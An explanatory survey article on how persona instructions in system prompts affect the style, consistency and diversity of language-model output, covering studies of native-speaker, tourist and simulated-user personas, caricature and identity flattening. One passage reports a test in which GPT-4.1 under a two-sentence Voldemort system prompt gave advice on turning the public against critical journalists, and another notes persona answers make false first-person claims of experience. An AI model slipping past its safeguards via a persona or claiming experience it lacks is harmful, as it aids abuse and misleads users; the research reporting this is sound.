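# Persona instructions in system prompts and their effect on the style, consistency and diversity of language-model output

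## What is a persona instruction, and what can it change?

A persona instruction is a sentence or short profile that gives a language model a person, or a kind of person, to write as. It can be as brief as "You are a native Korean speaker" or as long as a page of biography for an invented tourist with a job, a home town and a dislike of museums. Companies write persona instructions to give a product a recognisable voice, and researchers write thousands of them in the hope of getting more varied text from a single model.

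The word "persona" is used broadly. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) define it as a role or character describing the traits or capabilities that a model's output should reflect. The 162 personas they tried include "engineer", "middle-class person", "Fatima from Arabia" and Fidel Castro. Each instruction had the form "You are a" followed by the persona.

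### How a chat model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a long product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

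The prompt appears in every factor, so a persona sentence at the top conditions the five-hundredth token as well as the first. It also affects later tokens indirectly through earlier ones, since opening a reply with "Aye" makes further pirate talk more likely. The formula does not specify how strongly the persona still influences the output after five hundred tokens of other text.

Features of a prompt that are not meant as instructions can also affect the output. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, removing markdown (the symbols that mark headings and bold type) from a prompt can reduce the markdown in the answer.

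Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives each candidate token a raw score. The software divides the scores by the temperature, takes the exponential of each, and scales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidates score 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, the first candidate's probability is about 87 percent, and at 2 it is about 51 percent. Temperature never changes the candidates' ranking, but a persona instruction can make the third candidate the most likely because it changes the scores themselves.

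Models also react to trivial changes of wording, so it is hard to tell a persona's effect from that of a paraphrase. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore added a control group consisting of "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, to keep chance out of the comparison. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the real personas produced more variation than the paraphrases did. The persona went in the system message for the three models that accepted one and at the start of the prompt for the other four. All seven models are now old, so the control is more useful today than any particular figure.

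The first and longest phase of training produces a base model, which only continues text. It will complete a half-written recipe or add an angry reply to an angry forum thread. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and suits human preferences. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, that the models can continue any text but have been fine-tuned on conversations to play one participant, the assistant.

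Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. If they are right, a persona instruction is a request for another of those characters, and it works against the model's tendency to play the one that post-training favoured. They offer this as a way of thinking about assistants and support it with evidence from models' behaviour and internals. The practical use of personas does not depend on whether they are right.

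A chat model's default voice is the style it uses when nobody has assigned a persona. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for a professional tone, like that of a colleague rather than a close friend. The default voice also changes over time. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 include a change to GPT-5.3 Instant that cuts teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Anyone who compares a persona with "no persona" is therefore comparing it with the company's default at the time.

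A persona instruction can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, usually by an application's developer, to set how the model should behave. The user's message is what the person at the keyboard types. In Anthropic's example for programmers, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" is in a field called "system", and the question about sorting a list is a separate user message. OpenAI's Model Spec uses "system" only for messages from OpenAI itself and calls text from the application's developer a "developer" message. Both kinds of message count as system prompts in the ordinary sense.

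The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, but post-training makes the placement matter. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow the developer's instructions over the user's when the two conflict. A result obtained with the persona in the system prompt may therefore not hold when the persona is in the user message, or vice versa, and published work is not always clear about which placement it tested. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) presents its experiment as a test of personas in system prompts, but one of its four model families, Flan-T5, has no separate place for a system prompt.

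### Style, consistency and diversity

Style is how a model expresses something. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's selectable personalities shows each one answering the same questions. Asked whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient personality replies that "several ant species, mainly in the tribe Attini, cultivate fungi for food." The Cynical personality gives the same fact in a different voice, calling the ants "weirdly good at it" and adding that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive.

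OpenAI states that a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, but in its own examples the advice also differs. When a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation, the default answer is to take a slow breath and make eye contact, the Efficient answer is to choose one core message and repeat it, and the Cynical answer is to check your zipper. OpenAI prints only one answer per personality, however, and a second default answer might well have suggested choosing a core message. Separating the persona's effect from random variation would take many answers from each personality.

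Consistency is whether a model keeps the same voice within a conversation and across conversations. Within a conversation, a model playing a pirate is consistent if its fortieth reply still sounds like the same pirate as its second. Researchers call the gradual loss of the character "persona drift". Across conversations, a shop that gives its chatbot one system prompt wants it to have the same persona with every customer.

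Diversity is how much a set of answers differ from one another. Content diversity is the number of different ideas, however they are worded. One crude way to measure it is to ask for a dinner suggestion in a hundred separate conversations and count the different dishes. Lexical diversity is how little the texts repeat the same words, phrases and grammatical patterns. Answers can be diverse in content but repetitive in wording, for example if they name a hundred different dishes but all open with "Looking for something cozy?" Homogeneity is similarity among texts that could have differed in wording, style or ideas.

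One persona can raise consistency and lower diversity at the same time. In an invented example, the default voice suggests twelve different dishes across a hundred requests. "You are a native Korean speaker" might reduce that to five, because it makes Korean dishes more likely and all others less likely. This suits someone who wants a stable character but not someone who wants a long menu. Splitting the hundred requests among twenty personas, each suggesting only two dishes, could produce as many as forty different dishes in total, or as few as two if every persona suggests the same pair.

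The variety in a pool of answers comes from the spread of answers within each persona and the differences between personas. Adding personas increases variety only through those differences, and only if the new personas lead to answers that the old ones did not. A persona can also be both consistent and diverse, since a well-drawn character can keep the same voice while expressing new ideas.

Dishes are easy to count, but most texts have to be compared in other ways. One way is to have a model convert each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by treating them as arrows in space and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Zheng and colleagues used it to measure how close a persona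 sentence was in meaning to the question after it. Embedding similarity mixes topic and wording, so two recipes for the same stew will score as similar even if one is written in a pirate's voice.

Another instrument is the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. In June 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 test items for personas, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. One item asks the model to step out of any character and state who it really is. The judge uses a written rubric to mark whether the model still presents itself as the persona. Judges make large experiments easier to run, but the scores can depend heavily on how the experimenters phrase the question. For example, one item tests whether a model playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, would explain away modern knowledge in character. The score fell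 from 0.94 to 0.55 when the team replaced a leading question with an open one.

### Personas for the assistant, for a simulated user, and plain style instructions

Most of the examples so far assign a persona to the assistant, telling it to answer as a pirate, a lawyer or a Korean speaker. This is easily confused with telling the model about its audience. Zheng and colleagues tested both, with "You are a lawyer" in one set of prompts and "You are talking to a fireman" in another. ChatGPT's custom instructions combine the two, covering both what the model should know about the user and how it should respond, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026).

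A simulated-user persona is an instruction to a model that writes the human side of a conversation. A developer testing a refund chatbot might instruct a second model to be an impatient customer whose parcel is two weeks late, then let the two models talk. Post-training has taught the second model to be a courteous, well-organised helper, but this role requires it to be rude, vague and bad at explaining the problem. A simulation can also fail in a way that an assistant persona usually cannot, because the message may sound exactly like an impatient customer but no longer ask for the refund. Tests of simulated users therefore need to check whether the message sounds like the persona (style adoption) separately from whether it still asks for the same thing (intent preservation).

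A plain style instruction, such as "Be brief" or Anthropic's suggested "Respond directly without preamble", involves no person. In December 2025, OpenAI added similar controls to ChatGPT that let users choose more, less or default for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

A style instruction specifies the feature to change, whereas a persona instruction specifies a person and leaves the model to fill in the features from whatever its training text associated with such people, including features nobody asked for. Luz de Araujo and Roth cite a case from earlier work by Gupta and colleagues in which a model with the persona of a physically disabled person apologised that it was therefore unable to do mathematical calculations. A style instruction such as "Be brief" is very unlikely to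 cause that kind of error. However, a persona can also convey many small habits of speech that would be too tedious for a developer to list.

Some persona instructions are hard to distinguish from style instructions. ChatGPT's Friendly and Candid personalities have no biography, and OpenAI defines a personality as a style and tone. These personalities are closer to a set of style instructions than to a native-speaker persona.

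### Where persona instructions are in use

Personas are most visible in chat products. ChatGPT offers a default personality and six others (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical), and changing the personality affects existing conversations as well as new ones. A system prompt is at least part of the mechanism. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI used what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update" to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. If a user who has selected Friendly asks for a Python script or an email draft, the output is meant to follow the request and its context, without Friendly's chattiness. Saved memories and instructions given during the chat can also override the personality.

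Developers who build on these models write their own persona instructions. Anthropic's current guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, recommends setting a role in the system prompt to focus behaviour and tone, and claims that even one sentence makes a difference. For role-play and branded characters, Anthropic's older page *Keep Claude in character* recommends a fuller description that includes personality, background and quirks.

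Consistency matters most in role-play, but a model can sound convincingly like a character when little else about its behavior has changed. Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Voldemort persona in several ways. When they supplied biographical examples in the conversation, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but refused, as an assistant ordinarily would, to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. Given a two-sentence system prompt instead, it introduced itself in much the same way but gave advice on turning the public against the journalists.

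User simulation and data generation are less visible, but they account for much of the research on diversity. A synthetic dataset is a collection of texts written by a language model, often to train or test other models. To keep the texts from repeating one another, a data generator can draw on a persona bank, a large collection of persona descriptions. It adds one description to the prompt along with the task, saves the answer, and starts a new prompt with the next description. The main concern is whether different personas, such as a retired bus driver and a graduate student in chemistry, lead the model to write different things. Drift hardly matters, because each persona has to last for only a reply or two.

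## What changes when a model is told to be a native speaker or a well-travelled tourist?

Suppose a visitor asks a chat model, "What should I do with one free evening in Seoul?" The three answers below are invented examples, not real output.

- With no persona: "Gwangjang Market is a popular choice for street food. Afterwards, you can walk along Cheonggyecheon Stream or visit N Seoul Tower for views of the city. The subway stops at around midnight, so check the time of your last train."
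- As a native Korean speaker: "If it's warm, do what we do and go to the Han River. Buy ramyeon and a beer at the convenience store in Yeouido, order some chicken and stay on the grass until it gets cold."
- As a well-travelled tourist: "I've eaten at night markets from Taipei to Marrakech, and Gwangjang is still one of my favourites. Sit at a counter and point at whatever your neighbour is having. I'd skip the tower, because every big city has one."

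The most obvious difference is that both personas add first-person claims, which the answer without a persona lacks. The native speaker's "what we do" implies membership of a community, and the tourist's answer mentions years of travel. A language model has neither, so these phrases mislead any reader who takes them as accounts of real experience.

The vocabulary and the recommendations change too. "Ramyeon" appears where the default voice would probably say "instant noodles". The native speaker's answer replaces the whole list with a riverside picnic, while the tourist's answer keeps the market and drops the tower. The answers are also written for different readers. Having chicken delivered to a riverbank is easy for someone who speaks Korean and has a local phone, but much harder for the visitor who asked. The tourist's answer is written for someone who can't read the menu.

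Neither instruction includes any of these details, so the model has to supply them. "You are a native Korean speaker" specifies only a language, and many native speakers live in Busan or Los Angeles and have never picnicked in Yeouido. A well-travelled tourist could be a backpacker or a retired diplomat.

A persona could in principle change the pronouns a model uses without changing the sights it lists, or the reverse. Native-speaker personas have had one large, careful test, but its questions are about colleagues and relatives, not cities. There is less evidence on tourist personas, and most of it is indirect.

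### Two ways to get a "Korean" answer

To learn how a model's advice varies between languages, a researcher can have it write the advice in Korean and then translate the result. An easier method is to tell the model it is a native Korean speaker and let it answer in English. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether the easier method gives the same advice.

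Won and Hu took their 600 questions from Interpersonal Skills, a Stack Exchange forum, with 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. One was about how to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced. They left out questions tagged with a particular country. They covered 13 languages: English, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Persian, Turkish, German, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The eight models were three from the Gemma 4 family, two from the Qwen 3.6 family, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

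Every prompt was a single user message, with no system message. In the persona condition, the message contained the sentence "You are a native Korean speaker" (or the equivalent for another language), the original English question, and an instruction to answer in English without explanation. The English baseline used the same message without the persona sentence, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that sentence. The same sentence might have a stronger or weaker effect in a system prompt, which the experiment did not test.

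For native-language generation, the model received a question translated into another language and answered in that language. It then translated its answer into English in response to a separate prompt. Won and Hu also ran two conditions to help identify the source of any difference. In the first, they translated the question into the other language and back before the model answered in English. In the second, the model received the question in the foreign language but answered in English.

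They measured the results in four ways:

- LIWC, a program that counts words in dictionary categories, scored 12 features of each answer, such as affiliation (words like "we" and "our"), positive tone and references to other people.
- GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and social attunement, which means attention to people's feelings and to the relationship.
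- GPT-4o also rated eight kinds of practical guidance, including action planning, problem solving and reframing. Won and Hu adapted these from a taxonomy of techniques for changing people's behaviour.
- In a separate task, each model had to choose one of three actions for each question. Confrontation means raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority. Disengagement means pausing or reducing contact. Redirection means taking a less direct route, such as mediation or a different channel of communication.

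### Warmer words and less practical guidance

One question is about a boyfriend who responds to all feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's translated Korean answer suggests telling him "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". With the Korean-speaker persona, the suggested reply includes "I'm asking you to take responsibility". The judge gave the translated answer 5 for social attunement and the persona answer 3. When the model had to pick an action, it chose redirection in the Korean condition and confrontation in the persona condition.

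The table gives Won and Hu's averages over the 12 non-English languages and all eight models. The first four columns of numbers are differences from the English baseline, in standard deviations.

| Condition | Social attunement | Emotional expressiveness | Positive tone | Practical guidance | Confrontation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.1% |
| Question translated and back-translated | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.09 | 35.4% |
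| Foreign-language question, English answer | −0.12 | −0.07 | +0.08 | −0.32 | 30.1% |
| Native-language generation, then translation | −0.38 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.54 | 28.8% |
| Native-speaker persona, English throughout | −0.59 | −0.48 | +0.18 | −0.98 | 32.3% |

The persona's answers contained more words about affiliation, other people, and helping or kindness than answers generated in the native language, and their tone was more positive. Yet the judge rated them as less concrete, less formal, less emotionally expressive and less socially attuned. Both results can hold because LIWC counts words like "we" and "together" regardless of context, while a judge can detect that a cheerful paragraph never considers how the boyfriend will react.

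The drop in practical guidance is the largest effect in the table. A single sentence about the speaker's native language lowered the score by almost one standard deviation, although it didn't specify how detailed the advice should be. Won and Hu suggest that the persona encourages a recognisable social stance, while generation in the language keeps more of the step-by-step reasoning. The models may also have written shorter answers with the persona, which would have left less room for plans and contingencies. In Won and Hu's worked examples for German and Dutch, the native-language answer is longer.

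The German example also shows that a persona may not add much local colour. A husband asks what to do about a wife who keeps changing their plans. With the German-speaker persona, Gemma 4 31B proposes a "confirmation window" of 24 to 48 hours, after which plans are final. Nothing in the answer marks its writer as German, and it lacks anything like the "what we do" in the Seoul illustration. The instruction to give only a direct answer probably discouraged such phrases, so an ordinary chat with the same persona might contain more of them.

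### Which action the models recommended

The persona had much less effect on the models' choice of action. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in the English baseline, 32.3% with the persona and 28.8% with native-language generation. Redirection rose from 52.0% to 53.4% with the persona and 57.6% with native-language generation. The mix of actions differed significantly from the baseline with native-language generation but not with the persona.

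With a native-speaker persona, the model's choice of action stayed close to the English default, but its open-ended advice moved further from the English baseline than it did when the model answered in the speaker's language. The persona also changed different aspects of the advice in different proportions than the change of language did.

Two extra conditions help explain why the model chose confrontation less often. Translating the question into the foreign language and back raised confrontation slightly, to 35.4%, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the fall. Giving the model the question in the foreign language, while still having it answer in English, lowered confrontation to 30.1%, which is about three-quarters of the full shift. For this outcome, reading the problem in Korean seems to have mattered more than being told to be a Korean speaker.

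The persona did preserve some differences between languages. The averages for four language groups were:

| Language group | Confrontation, persona | Confrontation, native-language generation |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| Arabic, Persian and Turkish | 31.5% | 27.5% |
| Romance | 33.4% | 30.7% |
| Germanic | 37.0% | 34.1% |

The persona gives the same ranking of these groups as native-language generation, but its figures are about three to five points higher. A researcher who used personas to estimate the actual rates would therefore overestimate every one, and would also understate the gap between East Asian and Germanic languages.

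The persona's effect also varied by topic. By the judge's scores, it reduced practical guidance by 1.19 standard deviations for questions about friends and 1.13 for questions about work, but by only 0.72 for questions about relationships. Social attunement fell by 0.98 for questions about work and by 0.24 for those about relationships.

### Different models, different effects

The averages combine models that behaved quite differently:

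| Model | Guidance, persona | Guidance, native-language generation | Confrontation, persona | Confrontation, native-language generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.15 | −0.23 | 30.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.51 | −0.46 | 36.8% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 | −0.34 | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.39 | −0.75 | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −1.08 | −0.57 | 30.3% | 29.0% |

The large loss of practical guidance occurred in GPT-4o and the open models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the persona reduced guidance slightly less than native-language generation did, and with GPT-5.5 the two reductions were almost equal. The confrontation gap followed nearly the opposite pattern. It was 11 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 for GPT-5.5, but under 3 points for every Gemma and Qwen model, and slightly reversed for two of the Gemmas.

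GPT-5.5 is also a poor illustration of the finding on social attunement. Its persona answer in the boyfriend example is less attuned than its native-language answer, but averaged over all questions and languages, the persona lowered the model's attunement less (by 0.26) than native-language generation did (by 0.71).

Stronger models have since replaced all eight. If current models resemble Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a native-speaker persona may no longer make advice much less practical than writing in the language would. The difference in recommended action would be more likely to remain. However, two models are weak evidence for this prediction.

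### How well the findings held up

Won and Hu checked whether the result depended on the exact persona sentence by trying two longer versions, a native speaker "who grew up using that language" and one "who currently uses that language". They used 100 questions, 12 languages and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smallest Gemma. Of 17 measures of style, 14 kept the same direction under all three wordings, and the other three had originally shown no significant effect. All eight kinds of practical guidance remained lower than under native-language generation, and confrontation remained more common. The losses of emotional expressiveness and attunement shrank with "currently uses", so small additions to a persona can change the size of an effect without reversing it.

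Bad translation was another possible cause. To choose a translation of each question, Won and Hu generated 32 candidates, translated each one back into English four times, and compared the results with the original by embedding similarity. The average similarity was 0.928, with Japanese lowest at 0.876 and Spanish highest at 0.976. They then repeated the analysis with only the 4,015 of 7,200 translations that scored at least 0.95. The differences in the judge's style ratings kept their direction in 59 of 60 comparisons. With the persona, practical guidance was still lower in all 96 comparisons and confrontation was still more common in all 12 languages. But only 139 of the 600 Japanese questions passed the filter, so the check is weaker for Japanese than for Spanish.

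The filter tests the translation of the questions. Unlike the persona's answers, the native-language answers were also translated into English. If translation makes prose more formal, for example, the added formality would look like a property of native-language generation.

It is also unclear whether the native-language prompts asked for a direct answer without explanation. Won and Hu say they did, but their list of instructions in each language contains only the equivalent of "Answer". If the models saw only the short version, they were freer to elaborate in their native-language answers, and some of the gap in guidance would be an artefact of the prompts. The comparison between the persona and the English baseline avoids this problem because both prompts, as printed, include the full instruction.

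To check GPT-4o's ratings, Won and Hu had Claude Sonnet 5 rate three models' answers to 100 of the questions. The two sets of ratings agreed on the direction of all five style effects and seven of the eight effects on guidance. The exception was "feedback", which showed a moderate loss in GPT-4o's ratings and almost none in Claude Sonnet 5's. Agreement was no weaker for answers that GPT-4o had written. The study had no human raters, so both models' ratings could still differ from people's in the same way. It also did not compare either kind of answer with what native speakers would say, so it shows that the two methods differ but not which produces more authentic answers.

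### The tourist as the person asking

No published experiment appears to have compared an assistant's default answers about cities with those it gives when told to be a well-travelled tourist. In most travel research, the traveller is the user rather than the assistant. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, describes the user as a business guest whose company pays for everything, or as a student travelling the world on a budget. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the request itself opens with a first-person introduction, such as one from a family of four with two young children.

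The closest direct evidence on city recommendations comes from Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*. They asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Every request used the same system message, which introduced the model as a restaurant recommendation assistant. The user's message gave the diner's age, sex, income and one of four residence types. For Back Bay in Boston, the four types were residents of Back Bay, of a neighbouring area and of another part of Boston, and tourists. Combining these attributes gave 320 profiles.

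In the stricter version of the experiment, each model received a list of 100 real restaurants within five kilometres and had to choose ten. As the profile changed from local resident to tourist, the chosen restaurants became steadily more expensive, further from the centre of the neighbourhood and less visited. Their customers also came from a wider mix of incomes. The tourist and resident profiles had the same distribution of incomes, so income differences cannot explain the higher prices.

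The models returned only names and addresses, so the answers had no tone of voice, but the recommendations still changed. The change of content in the Seoul illustration therefore need not be a side effect of the change of voice.

Some of this is good service, since visitors and residents want different things. Chen and colleagues gave every profile the same budget, high enough to cover most of the restaurants, to separate what users can afford from other assumptions in the models' output. Eight of the 13 previously significant differences between groups remained significant, so the output evidently reflected assumptions about users' tastes as well as their money.

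A tourist and a resident got different selections, but on average, 41.5% of the restaurants on a list were never selected for any of the 320 profiles.

None of this shows what happens when the model itself is told to be the tourist. The effect could even go the other way. An assistant advising a tourist might suggest an expensive dinner, while one playing a seasoned traveller might scorn restaurants that cater to tourists.

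In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a traveller persona with an age group and level of education, a departure airport, and a list of 300 airports in the United States. The model had to assign a probability to each destination. The researchers compared the resulting distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they overlap less. Changes to the prompt, including its demographic details and the season, produced divergences of 0.13 to 0.33. Switching between Llama models of different sizes had a larger effect, producing divergences of 0.36 to 0.50 with the same prompt. The personas varied in age and education, but not in travel experience.

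Two other studies cover parts of the missing experiment. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) compared an enthusiastic travel planner with a neutral one in a field experiment with paying participants. The experiment tested tone, which a plain style instruction can set, and did not give the planner a past as a traveller. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), models listed local places and events accurately, but participants found the answers "researched" and did not think they came from a local.

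The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would ask the same city questions under all three conditions from the Seoul illustration, collect many answers to each, and separately count first-person claims, places named and knowledge assumed. They would also test the persona in both the system prompt and the user's message.

### Personas that rewrite the traveller's question

Developers also use personas to write the traveller's side of the conversation. *SynthTRIPs* (2025), for example, generated travel queries with no persona, with a persona, and with a persona plus an example to imitate. The aim is usually to vary the style of a request without changing its content, which is difficult.

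The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) gives a clear example. BlueLM-GUI, built by the phone maker vivo, is a model that operates a phone's apps on the user's behalf. To produce training requests, a language model plays one of eight user personas: an average user, a college student, a programmer, a business professional, a senior citizen, a delivery rider, a travel blogger or a stay-at-home mother. The report calls the persona a "style filter" over tone, wording and habits, and illustrates the personas with the same task, downloading an English translation pack for offline use.

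The personas were meant to change only the style of the request, but four of the eight examples no longer specify English. The programmer's version still does ("English offline pack. Download."). The travel blogger, whose style the report gives as "enthusiastic and lively", is flying to Thailand and says "save me a translation pack, quick!" without mentioning English, so an assistant could reasonably download Thai. The student, the senior citizen and the mother don't mention English either, and the mother adds a second task, looking up baby-food recipes.

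In a single short request, the travel blogger persona adds only a destination and an excited tone marked by exclamation points. Nothing in the request suggests an experienced traveller, who would know to download the pack before leaving home.

A longer persona can change the request even more. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote existing user messages in the voices of invented people. One message asked for free or inexpensive things for tourists to do in Genk, Belgium. The persona chosen to rewrite it lives in Vienna and likes hidden breakfast spots.

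The new version is in colloquial German and includes "nu wo", a filler phrase listed in the profile. The request is still for things that are free or very cheap, but it excludes museums and specifies real local places like the breakfast spots "bei uns in wien" ("back home in Vienna"), preferably ones that have existed for 20 years without becoming well known. Any café recommendation must come with a photograph of the coffee as proof.

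A list of parks, churches and free museums would answer the original question well but not the rewritten one. A developer who used the rewrite to test a travel assistant would think they were testing only its tolerance for Viennese slang, when they had also made the task harder. Doan and colleagues had an LLM judge label the rewrite three times, and each time the label was "added content".

The rewriter used the persona's Viennese background as a standard of comparison in the message, although nobody had asked about Vienna. The persona is neither a native of Genk nor an experienced visitor to it. The rewriter used both the home town and the hobby from the profile, even though its instructions prohibited adding new requests or content from the persona's background.

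Another travel request from the same dataset kept its meaning when rewritten. The original asked for a low-cost trip to Albania from 7 to 18 August 2023, with budget airlines, the cheapest point of entry and a day-by-day plan. The rewrite, in the persona of a junior machine-learning engineer from Zaporizhzhia, was in Ukrainian in Latin letters, mixed with English phrases such as "low-cost trip" and "budget airlines". It kept the dates and all three demands, and the judge labelled it the same request all three times. Perhaps a request with dates and a list of requirements leaves a rewriter less to invent than an open question about things to do, but two examples can't establish that.

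The Genk rewrite is not typical of the dataset. Doan and colleagues chose it from a search for messages in which details of the profile were easy to trace. By their strict labels, about three in four rewritten messages keep the exact request. They did not intend rewrites like the Genk one, and the strict subset they recommend excludes them.

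## Does the text resemble how such people write?

The rewritten request about Genk repeatedly mentioned Vienna because the persona lived there. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) studied a general form of this problem, which they called caricature, where the text exaggerates the features that distinguish the persona and neglects the topic. In one of their examples, GPT-4's comments about computers and electronics focused on identity when it wrote as a nonbinary person, but were about computers when it wrote simply as "a person".

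### How to measure a caricature

Cheng and colleagues put the persona inside the request, as in "A [persona] posted the following comment on [topic] to an online forum". For simulated interviews, they used a self-description that began "I am". Researchers who compare generated text with how such people write usually don't specify whether the persona wording went in the system prompt or the user's message.

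GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. For comparison, it also wrote comments on each topic as "a person" and comments as each persona with no topic given.

The first measure, individuation, is how accurately a classifier can tell the persona's comments from those of "a person". Cheng and colleagues trained the classifier on the embeddings of 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. If it does no better than guessing (50%), the persona has made no detectable difference and the texts can't be caricatures. Average accuracy was above 50% for every persona, and above 95% for every persona in the interviews.

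A persona is supposed to make some difference, so they also measured exaggeration. They found the words that were significantly more common in the persona-only texts, and those that were more common in the topic-only texts. They averaged the embeddings of each group of words and subtracted the topic average from the persona average. This gives a direction in the embedding space that points away from the topic and towards the persona. The cosine between a text and this direction measures how far the text leans towards the persona. They then rescaled the result:

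exaggeration = (C − C_topic) / (C_persona − C_topic)

C is the average cosine for the texts under test, C_topic is the average for the topic-only texts, and C_persona is the average for the persona-only texts. If these were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the score would be (0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A score of 0 means the persona's comments lean no further towards the persona than those of "a person", and a score of 1 means they lean as far as comments written with no topic.

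In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, and the scores fell as Cheng and colleagues made the health topic more specific in steps. Specificity may also explain why Won and Hu's German persona showed so little that was German, since the question was about one wife's changes of plan. Similarly, "Write about travel" should invite more stereotypes from a tourist persona than a question about one free evening in Seoul, although nobody has measured this.

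A low score does not rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona had one of the lowest scores, yet when GPT-4 wrote comments as a woman without being given a topic, one of them praised a new vacuum cleaner. The method also compares GPT-4's texts only with other texts by GPT-4, so it can't show whether they resemble what real people write.

### Insiders, outsiders and the model

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models given an identity answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imitating them. The study recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including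 GPT-4, received the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America".

On the question of what it is like to be a member of the group, there were 24 comparisons for each identity (six measures of similarity for each of four models). The models' answers were significantly closer to those of imitators than to those of members of the group in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the counts were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48, in the same order. The effect did not appear in narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a message was toxic.

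When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person discussing immigration has no particular reason to bring this up, though a sighted person imagining blindness might well do so.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain this by the way people write. Authors seldom state their own identity, so a text that contains the words "a blind person" is often by someone who isn't blind. The explanation probably applies to "a native Korean speaker" too, since Koreans writing about dinner rarely mention their first language. As a partial test, Wang and her colleagues replaced some identity labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" for "a Black man". The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of insiders, with some exceptions, but names helped less for White men and women.

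The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' real members did. This held for all four models on every question and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from a GPT model tended to cover only three points. When answering as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about the same difficulty, other people ignoring their pronouns. One real participant called the matter "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they".

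Raising the temperature did not solve GPT-4's lack of variety. Its output matched the participants' variety of words only at a temperature of 1.4, where it became nonsensical, and it never matched their variety of meaning.

The researchers attribute flattening to a training objective that rewards likely text, and they expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. This part of their argument is weaker, because if 70% of writers give one answer and 30% another, a model scores best by reproducing the 70/30 split, not by always giving the first answer. Post-training is a more plausible cause, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models. If that is right, a change in post-training could make models more or less flat, and the 2023 figures are a poor guide to current models.

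### Passing for a local

The 230 volunteers in *A Turing Test for "Localness"* came from one county in the upper Midwest of the United States. In each live text chat, one person asked questions to find out whether their partner was local to the questioner's city. The partner, who could be a local, a nonlocal or a model, tried to pass as a local.

The models were Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long since replaced. Their instruction began "Act as a lifelong resident" and included requests for slang, follow-up questions and replies of one or two sentences. The software delayed each reply to imitate human typing.

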